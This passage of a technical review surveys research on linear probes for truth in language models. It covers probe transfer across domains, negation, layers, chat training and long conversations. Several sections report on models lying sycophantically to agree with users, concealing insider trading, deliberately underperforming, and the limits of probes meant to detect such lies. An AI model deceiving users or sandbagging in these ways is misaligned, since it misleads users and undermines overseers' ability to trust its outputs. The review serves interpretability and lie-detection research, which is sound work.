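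They also found some evidence for global directions. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, they sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend in any one corpus, but only 1.9% did in all four. That is still more than the roughly 0.5% expected if the corpora were unrelated, which is the product of the four single-corpus rates. In most of these cases, the trend also ran in the same direction in all four corpora, which would happen by chance only one time in eight.

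A trained probe is less likely to produce the illusion than a neuron interpreted from ten sentences, because labels tie the probe's direction to a concept across its whole training set, though not beyond it.

### Mapping activation space region by region

If regions differ in their geometry, one can map them first and describe each separately. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that needs no concept labels. It treats every activation as a draw from one of K Gaussian clouds. An activation from cloud k has the form

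h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the ten columns of Wₖ span the directions along which its activations mainly vary, and z gives an activation's ten coordinates along those columns. The noise is independent in each dimension, and all regions share its diagonal covariance Ψ. The covariance of region k is then Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ. Using only ten columns keeps the number of parameters manageable. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, a full covariance matrix would need about 8.4 million free parameters per region, while Wₖ has about 41,000.

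To fit the model, Shafran and colleagues collected 100 million activations at one layer on text from The Pile, a large text dataset. They ran K-means, which groups points around their nearest centres, on 4 million activations to get starting values for the centres μₖ. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, the directions, the noise and each region's overall weight πₖ to make the activations as probable as possible. They repeated this with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

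A new activation belongs to region k with posterior probability

Rₖ(h) = πₖ N(h | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(h | μⱼ, Cⱼ),

where N is the Gaussian density. This differs from picking the nearest centre. An activation can lie far from μₖ and still probably belong to region k, if it lies along a direction in which that region is wide.

Some regions are narrow, such as one around the word "National", where local directions separate sports leagues from government committees. Others are broad, such as one for genres of film and fiction. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as K grew, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at K = 32,000. Larger concepts tend to cover several regions. For example, happiness and surprise have their own regions within a neighbourhood about emotions. Of the regions that Shafran and colleagues checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

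The best probe direction can differ between two regions even when the concept shifts activations in exactly the same way in both, because the direction also depends on the covariance within each class. Suppose that true and false statements have means at +(1, 1) and −(1, 1) from the centre of each region. The variances within each class along the two axes are 1 and 4 in region A, and 4 and 1 in region B. The formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) then gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.25) in A and (0.25, 1) in B. The probe for A is right 86.8% of the time in A but only 73.2% in B, even after we move its threshold to B's centre.

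Shafran and colleagues tested their regions on a localisation benchmark, which measures whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a given variable. Changing that part should change the model's answer. In Gemma, their method scored 85.7 for the continent of a place, compared with 71.7 for sparse autoencoders and 84.2 for distributed alignment search, a strong method that learns from labels. For the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, it scored 80.2, compared with 92.0 for distributed alignment search. When they used only the centres μₖ, without the local directions, the continent score stayed at 86 but the multiple-choice score fell to 39. So some information lies in which region an activation occupies, and some only in its position within the region.

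To steer the models, they moved activations part of the way toward a region's centre. An automated judge rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. The median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one Llama layer. A supervised steering method and plain prompting did better.

These results support describing activations by region, but the regions don't show where any particular probe is valid. The mixture model groups activations by density, without using a probe's errors, so a probe might work across fifty of these regions or fail in half of one.

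### Region size against error

Making a linear description more accurate usually means shrinking the region it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that the region can have to be extremely small. Their local explanations also pair a simple classifier with a region, here one around a single input. The *local loss* is how often the simple classifier disagrees with the original classifier in that region, and the *local mass* is the share of all data that falls in it.

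Their example has data spread equally over three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with nearly equal radii. The classifier gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and the other label to the middle one. For any linear explanation of the classifier on a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d). That maximum mass is about one data point in 20,000 in ten dimensions, and less than one in 10⁴⁷ in a hundred dimensions.

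A large ball contains curved pieces of all three spheres, and no flat cut can separate the middle piece from the other two. A ball small enough to avoid this holds almost no data, because the share of a sphere within an angle φ of a given point shrinks roughly like (sin φ)^(d−1). Local explanations are also harder to verify in small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that the number of data points needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the data in the region.

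The theorem concerns explanations in input space rather than probes. The same geometry would cause the same problem for probes if activations lay on such spheres, but none of the shapes described above is as difficult to handle. The number of dimensions that matter may also be much smaller than the activation's full dimension, as it is for the truth datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. And a probe's region of validity can be long and thin rather than a ball, following the directions along which the concept's representation stays straight.

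### How far a single direction can reach

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. It distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The weekday circles are among the counterexamples to the strong version. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, including directions for the sentiment of film reviews, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset, so any such claim is local until someone extends it.

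There are also reasons to expect directions to work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that networks do much of their computation with matrix multiplications, which can manipulate a direction with little distortion. Networks also repeatedly normalise their activations, which may favour storing information in an activation's direction rather than its length. The paper describes the strong hypothesis as almost certainly false for language models, but says that directions approximate some concepts over a useful range.

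A concept can look non-linear because the researcher chose the wrong concept to probe for. Lee and colleagues describe an example from Nanda and colleagues, who probed a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. "Mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's turns. A probe for black stones trained only on Black's turns would therefore work well on those turns but give inverted answers on White's turns, even though the network's "mine" versus "yours" direction works on both.

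A flat cut that separates two classes is also weaker evidence than a consistent direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) counts a concept as directionally linear only if changing it from one value to another moves the activation along the same vector, whatever else the input contains. The weekdays nearly meet this condition for each pair of days, because new contexts mostly move all seven together and preserve their arrangement. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is therefore roughly the same in every context, but it differs from the vector from Thursday to Friday.

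Activations can form a curve even when the model relies on a single straight direction. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, where they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers formed a curve, but replacing an activation's component along one direction with the component from another number often changed which of the two numbers the model chose. The model then combines the two numbers in a plane where a straight line separates cases in which the first is larger from cases in which the second is. Individual neurons compare the numbers only within limited ranges, and later neurons combine these local comparisons into one answer. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to comparison, and note that models may use the curved structure for other tasks, such as addition.

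## Do probes for truth carry over from one kind of statement to another?

Researchers have tested transfer more for truth than for any other concept, and their results look contradictory. A truth probe can work on topics absent from its training data, yet do worse than guessing when the word "not" is added to the sentences.

### The first classifiers and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. About half were true ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") and half false ("The hyena has a freshwater habitat"). They fed the statements to OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, and trained classifiers on its activations. The classifiers were small neural networks with three hidden layers, not linear probes. Each was trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth. Accuracy was fairly high,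 which suggested that the model represents truth in a way that doesn't depend on the subject.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30B, a later Meta model. For each subject and layer, they kept the best of ten classifiers, which reached 69% to 83% accuracy on subjects left out of training (higher on two overlapping sets about cities and capitals). They then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy on scientific facts.

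| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The classifiers trained only on affirmative statements did worse on negated facts than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. They would have scored about 18% if they had judged every claim as though the "not" were missing, so the inversion was only partial. On negated statements about companies, they scored 43% to 56%. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the tested facts and 550 labelled negations of company statements to the training data, but the classifiers still did little better than guessing.

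They conclude that the classifiers had learned a property that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general. They also argue that more data can't fully solve this, because people can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. A probe that detects "true and verifiable" will therefore score as well as one that detects "true". Only true statements that nobody can verify would distinguish the two probes, and nobody could label those.

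One way to avoid labels is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022. It takes pairs of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small only when one of them is near 0. But a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one makes both terms zero without any information about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found roughly this on LLaMA-30B. At the last layer, their probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues rescale the activations to hide which sentences contain a negation, but the rescaling didn't prevent the problem here. This kind of consistency also can't single out truth, because the probabilities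 of "true and commonly believed" and of its negation add up to 1 as well.

### A direction that flips with negation

Marks and Tegmark used simpler, more uniform datasets, such as statements that a city is in a certain country, their negations, and conjunctions of two such statements. They found directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures, and their mass-mean probes transferred better than other kinds. Training on a dataset together with its negated version also improved transfer.

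Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), gave a geometric explanation of the negation failure. They found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. It contains a general direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they are negated, and a polarity-sensitive direction, along which negation reverses that order. Call these g and q. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Apart from noise, an activation is then

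h = (a part that does not depend on truth) + t g + t p q.

For affirmative statements, the difference between the true and false means is 2(g + q), so a mass-mean probe trained on them has w = 2(g + q). For negated statements, the difference is 2(g − q). The probe's scores for true and false negated statements therefore differ on average by

2(g + q) · 2(g − q) = 4(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²).

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than q, drops to chance if they are equally long, and inverts if q is longer. The probe in the two-coordinate example, with h₁ = t + noise and h₂ = 2c + noise, inverted because c = tp and q is twice as long as g. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q from the difference of means, leaving g.

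The product tp indicates whether the claim would be true with any "not" removed, so it is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A network could plausibly determine whether Paris is in France before it determines how the "not" affects the sentence.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, TTPD, from the two directions. It distinguished simple true statements from simple false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy. It did better than the other classifiers they tried on unfamiliar types of statement, but only about as well as logistic regression on unfamiliar topics with a familiar sentence form.

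### Is a model's own answer correct?

Polarity explained only one of the failures. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether an answer the model had just written was correct, whereas earlier probes judged statements written by someone else. A model can write a wrong answer without representing it as wrong, so a probe for correctness may have to rely on signs of uncertainty.

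Researchers trained a probe on each of seven question-answering datasets, mainly using Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and applied it to the others. The datasets covered four kinds of task: general factual recall (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (one dataset), biology (one) and arithmetic (two). Probes trained on one factual recall dataset transferred to the other two, while the biology and arithmetic datasets were mostly isolated.

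Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and NQ, which transfer well, had a cosine above 0.7. Across pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59. Azizian and colleagues call the probes with low cosines nearly orthogonal. This is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60° and two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. They also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, less than 15% of the remaining coordinates overlapped. But when several coordinates carry the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can use different coordinates and still detect the same information.

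Azizian and colleagues' experiments with several tasks at once are better evidence. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six tasks' separate directions, with weights chosen for the seventh task, also did worse than that probe. If every probe's direction had combined a strong shared part with a task-specific part, this sum should have recovered much of the shared part. A more flexible classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chooses between them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

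They also tried choosing a threshold meant to let through at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task. The default threshold let through 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method brought the average down to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers. If a probe ranks answers badly, raising the threshold to reject more wrong answers also rejects many correct ones.

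### Is the model at fault, or the probe?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) answered Levinstein and Herrmann directly in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, arguing that the inconsistency between affirmative and negated statements lies in the language model and that better models have less of it. They trained four kinds of probe, three of them linear, on eight Llama models, using affirmative statements about six topics, and tested each probe on the negated versions.

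| Model | Topics (of six) on which probes beat chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The criterion is lenient, because an AUROC just above 0.5 counts as success, but the trend is still clear. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe hardly differed, which supports the view that the model matters more than the choice of classifier. Bao and colleagues also checked that the result didn't come from the probes themselves. The probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and all reached 1.0 on the real model.

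They found that probes carry over to much more than negated statements. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements did better than chance on sentences joined by "and" or "or", on multiple-choice exam questions, and on questions about a supplied text. On the exam questions, they had a higher AUROC than probes trained on such questions, so training data from the target domain is not always best.

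The probe gave a smaller practical gain on answers that the model had written itself. Of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers to TriviaQA questions, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. So a direction learned from statements carries some information about whether a model's own answers are correct, but not enough to filter them well.

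### Layers, counting and instructions

Bao and colleagues probed each model at only one layer, so their comparison doesn't separate a model's ability from the choice of layer. In April 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, showed how much the layer matters. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of that form. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

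The two directions from *Truth is Universal* account for this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third. From layer 16 on, the general direction explained the larger share. If we use these shares as estimates of ‖q‖² and ‖g‖², the formula above predicts inversion at layer 7, chance accuracy at layer 12, and successful transfer from layer 16 on. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing, which earlier studies observed because they happened to examine layer 12.

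The early probes probably detect whether the city and the country belong together. The description of them as capturing sentence polarity can't be quite right, because polarity is the same for all affirmative statements and so can't separate the true ones from the false ones.

Layer 12 is also where Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B. The two directions are about equally strong there, so it is not surprising that probing succeeded on four topics and failed on two, and a deeper layer might have done better. But the choice of layer can't explain everything, because Levinstein and Herrmann found failures in the last nine layers of LLaMA-30B, well after the point where the newer model recovers.

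Poulis and colleagues also varied how hard the statements were to check. The easiest factual tasks only require the model to recall one or two facts, while the harder ones require it to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Three arithmetic tasks contain sums with one, two or three operations. Probes became accurate in early to middle layers for recall, but only in later layers for arithmetic and counting.

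At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts transferred well to negations and conjunctions but poorly to counting. Training on statements closer to the target didn't help. A probe trained on "exactly 2" statements about two cities, which the model can solve by checking whether both are in the named country, reached only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, but along a direction that training on the two-city statements did not find. Performance dropped as soon as the lists had three cities, the shortest length at which the two-city shortcut no longer works.

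Transfer was not symmetric. A probe trained on one-operation sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on the factual recall tasks. Yet probes trained on one-operation sums did much worse on sums with two, and probes trained on two-operation sums stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. Apparent distance between subjects is therefore a poor guide to transfer. Geography was closer to simple arithmetic, for this purpose, than simple arithmetic was to longer arithmetic. (Harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the effect.)

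Poulis and colleagues also tested the effect of the prompt by putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the factual recall tasks, probes trained with this instruction had directions almost perpendicular to those of probes trained without it. At some layers, probes trained without the instruction lost much of their accuracy on statements with it. The instruction also improved some transfer. Probes trained on two-operation sums had transferred weakly to factual recall, but with the instruction they averaged 0.96 there. The Gemma models showed a different pattern of improvement, so this benefit may depend on the model family.

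In a control experiment, Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed the word "Answer", and the directions stayed close to those found with no instruction. Asking for an evaluation is therefore not enough to move the directions. The word "Answer" may make the model prepare its next word, and the probe then detects the coming "yes" or "no". An unrelated sentence followed by "Answer:" also moved the directions, though less, so the effect probably depends on both the word and the question.

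### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth, whereas the studies so far varied the statements' form, difficulty or prompt. Their statements are true or false by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), by empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), or by ordinary moral judgement. The moral set has 4,000 examples, and the others have about 1,200 each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements and made them false in different ways, so that the word "not" would not reveal which were false.

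They added two datasets about lying. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and mathematics questions to find its default answers, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and named an answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases, and these switches count as lies. Each lie is paired with an honest response in which the user named the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both, so agreement alone can't distinguish lies from honest answers.

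The *expectation-inverted* dataset uses Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but places them after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects false statements, Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies. This labelling is debatable, but it is meant to separate literal truth from what the user expects to hear.

The transfer results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at layer 33, were these:

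| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | The same dataset, held-out examples | Above 0.95 |
| Truth by definition | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five truth types | Either lying dataset | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Truth by definition | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| Everything together | Each dataset | About as high as the best single probe |

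The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset are reversed, so ordinary truth probes would have scored near 0 on it if they followed literal truth, and near 1 if they followed what the user expects. They scored 0.55, which fits neither account. The score in the other direction, 0.28, is what one would expect from a probe that had learned literal truth with the opposite sign, mixed with something else.

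Ying and colleagues also tested their probes on three existing benchmarks in which a model lies while role-playing, conceals insider trading, or deliberately underperforms. The probes transferred well for some pairs and poorly for others.

Later work found that probes have similar trouble detecting lies. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. When the answers come from different characters, a probe can score well by detecting the prompt rather than the falsehood. The paper describes current probes as far from reliable, and its co-authors include Bürger, who proposed a robust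 lie detector in 2024. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, finds that activation probes are also much less accurate when a model learned to lie in training than when a prompt told it to lie.

### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues based their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis on the failed transfers and the successful joint probe. They propose that activation space contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one, and that a probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of them.

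To look for both ends of the spectrum, they used a procedure called stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection). It starts with a probe trained on all domains together and then, like the erasure experiments of Kumar and colleagues, repeatedly projects out the probe's direction and fits a new probe. With the direction v scaled to length 1, each projection replaces an activation h with

h − (v·h) v,

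so each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. The first general direction found in this way classified between 85% (logical statements) and 100% (insider trading) of examples correctly, and the next few also did well in every domain.

The procedure removes these directions and others shared by groups of domains, then trains probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere, even for domains whose ordinary probes transfer almost perfectly. A domain whose probes transfer well can therefore still have directions of its own.

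It is less clear that these specific directions represent truth. Gemini wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it may have left cues in them. If Gemini worded its true statements about fiction differently from its false ones, that difference would also produce a direction that works only for fiction.

They looked for directions between the two extremes with LEACE, a concept-erasure method. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations (in the least-squares sense) that gives the two classes the same mean. The difference w·(μ₊ − μ₋) is then zero for every probe direction w, so no linear probe can extract useful information about that label. They erased one type of truth and then trained new probes on the others.

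Probes for the erased type fell to chance. Probes for the other types stayed almost perfect in their own domain, so they hadn't depended on the erased information. But they now transferred to only some domains, and which transfers failed depended on the type erased. This doesn't fit with there being only one shared truth direction, since erasing it should have damaged every transfer alike, or with each type having only its own direction, since erasing one should have left transfer between the others intact.

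Ying and colleagues also fitted a simple model in which each pair's AUROC above chance is a sum of contributions from subspaces shared by different groups of domains. It assigned the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains. Their claim that this mathematically validates their hypothesis is too strong, because the model assumes overlapping subspaces from the start. The fit can show that such subspaces account for the data, but it can't rule out other explanations.

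### Chat training and steering

Probes trained on other kinds of truth carried over to sycophantic lying better in *base models*, which have only learned to continue text, than in chat models, which developers make by training base models further. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on the truth types other than the moral one reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions they reached 0.62 and 0.59. These probes had a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the table, and for two Qwen models the gap appeared only with the stronger penalty.

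Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence shows that chat training changes both the geometry and the behaviour, but not that one change causes the other. The finding matters more directly for probes, because further training can change a truth probe's region of validity even if the inputs stay the same.

Finally, they tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a multiple of a truth direction inside Llama-8B and measured the change in

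log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively. They were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and negligible where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore reinforced answers that the model already preferred and rarely corrected mistakes.

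The test also favours the specific directions, because its questions are factual and most of those directions came from factual datasets. The general direction has to cover sycophantic lying as well, and the direction specific to sycophantic lying did even more harm than the general one. The ranking might be different on a test of sycophancy.

### Does failed transfer rule out a general direction?

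Levinstein and Herrmann, and later Azizian and colleagues, took failed transfer as evidence that models have no single representation of truth, or at least that probes don't find one. The first conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can have a general truth direction that a probe misses. In the two-coordinate example, h₁ is such a direction, but affirmative statements alone don't provide enough information to identify it.

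A probe can fail to carry over even when the model has a general truth direction. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements inverts on negated ones, but the general direction still explains about a tenth of the variance related to truth. Similarly, for lying, the joint probe of Ying and colleagues uses one direction to separate honest from dishonest examples across datasets, although probes trained on one of these datasets transfer to another at close to chance.

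We still learn something about a probe when it fails to transfer. Someone who plans to use a probe trained on plain facts to catch sycophantic lies needs to know that it scores about 0.55 on them. A better direction exists, but they can't find it without the right labels.

### Does a successful joint probe show one general notion of truth?

A joint probe can also succeed when the network stores truth in unrelated directions for different tasks, because the probe can add those directions together. Suppose truth shifts only the first coordinate in task A and only the second in task B, by ±2 in each case, with independent unit noise in both coordinates. A probe trained on A has w = (1, 0) and is right Φ(2) = 97.7% of the time on A and 50% on B. A probe trained on both tasks has w proportional to (1, 1). With w = (1, 1), truth shifts the score by ±2 in either task and the noise has variance 2,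 so the accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% on each.

Each added task adds noise to the sum. With seven such tasks, the accuracy would be Φ(2/√7) = 77.5%, but if truth shifted each coordinate by ±5 instead of ±2, it would be Φ(5/√7) = 97.1%. A probe that only sums task-specific directions can therefore be nearly perfect on many domains, as long as each domain is easy on its own.

Azizian and colleagues found something similar. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes, and about as well as the plain sum of those seven probes. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered and made the sum do badly. That doesn't follow, because seven copies of the same probe add up to a longer version of that probe, which ranks everything in the same order. The result does show that a joint probe can do this well without using any direction the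 separate probes missed.

Both groups found that joint training works on the tasks it includes, but Azizian and colleagues concluded that truth has many irreconcilable geometries, while Ying and colleagues concluded that a general direction exists. Part of the disagreement is over the word "general". The joint probe is enough to show that a general direction exists if "general" means only that a single direction separates true from false in every domain tested, but not if it means that the model uses one notion of truth throughout. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their universal directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output, which would explain the steering results.

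Testing a joint probe on a domain left out of training would help to separate the two possibilities. In the toy example, the joint probe falls to 50% on a third task that stores truth in a third coordinate, whereas a direction that the model shares between tasks would keep working. By this test, the correctness of a model's own answers looks mostly task-specific, because probes trained on six of Azizian and colleagues' tasks lost a lot of accuracy on the seventh. The truth of statements is clearly represented in a partly shared way, because transfer at 0.99 between definitional and empirical truth can't come from unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues also reported in 2024 that training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to new tasks. Whether the two kinds of lie share a direction is still open, because Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on both.

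Kinds of statement that often appear together in training text may be more likely to share a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a one-layer toy model that learns a linear truth direction when true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones, because telling true from false helps it predict the next words. Definitions and empirical facts often appear together in textbooks, so they may come to share a direction in this way. A chat model's sycophantic answers come from a different setting, so there is no particular reason to expect this mechanism to give them the same direction.

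## Can a probe stop holding during a single conversation?

In most of the transfer tests so far, researchers changed the statements. A probe can also fail on a question it classified correctly a few turns earlier, because an activation depends on all the text before it and a conversation keeps adding text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied fixed probes throughout several conversations with Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model, and found that the scores reversed on some questions.

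### One probe, many turns

Lampinen and colleagues needed yes/no questions that they could ask at any point in a conversation, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They had a language model write the questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true. "Yes" is therefore correct as often as "no", so a probe can't score well just by telling the two words apart. The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then trained the probe, a logistic regression, to separate factual from non-factual answers on 90% of the questions, each asked with no conversation before it.

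To track the probe, they computed a margin score over a set of questions:

margin = Σᵢ [ s(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − s(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ].

Here s is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. If the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. Like AUROC, the margin doesn't depend on b, so a negative margin means that the direction itself now tends to rank the answers the wrong way round. (The margin is a sum, so a few questions with large gaps can dominate it.)

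### Opposite day

The simplest test used a prompt of three exchanges. In the first, the user said it was opposite day and asked for opposite answers. The other two gave examples, one of which claimed that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone greatly weakened the separation between factual and non-factual answers to held-out science questions, and adding the examples reversed it. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Both effects also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but with more noise.

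This is the same problem as the correlate c in the two-coordinate example. Without a preceding conversation, the factual answer is nearly always the answer Gemma would give, so the training data can't separate being factual from being Gemma's answer. On opposite day, the factual answer is no longer the one Gemma would give.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a stronger probe, adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and labelling them by the facts. They used this probe for the longer conversations.

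### Consciousness and chakras

They replayed two prewritten conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research by Shanahan and Singler, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends by describing itself as a god. At several points they tested generic questions and questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

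In both conversations, the margin stayed positive for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic. The generic margin stayed positive partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on generic questions in these same conversations. That choice can't explain the reversal on the topic questions, which also appeared at other layers.

Probing a deeper layer didn't prevent the reversal, although it had fixed the inversion on negated statements in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In Gemma, the reversal appeared around layers 24 to 26, about where a probe could first detect factuality, and persisted through the later layers.

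It made little difference who had written the conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could, the topic margin still flipped. The role Gemma was playing mattered more. In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side Gemma was taking.

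Explicit fiction moved the margin far less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it. A story about a language model, also called Gemma, that gains consciousness changed it somewhat more.

The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B version showed hardly any. Model size could explain this, or the smallest model may make less use of the conversation.

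These results come from a handful of conversations and cover two concepts, factuality and ethics. The labels for the consciousness questions are also debatable, since it isn't settled what a language model should answer about its own experience. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, which is why Lampinen and colleagues included that conversation.

### The model's own answers

The probe's failures look different beside the answers that Gemma itself gave. The table shows how often they were correct.

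| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

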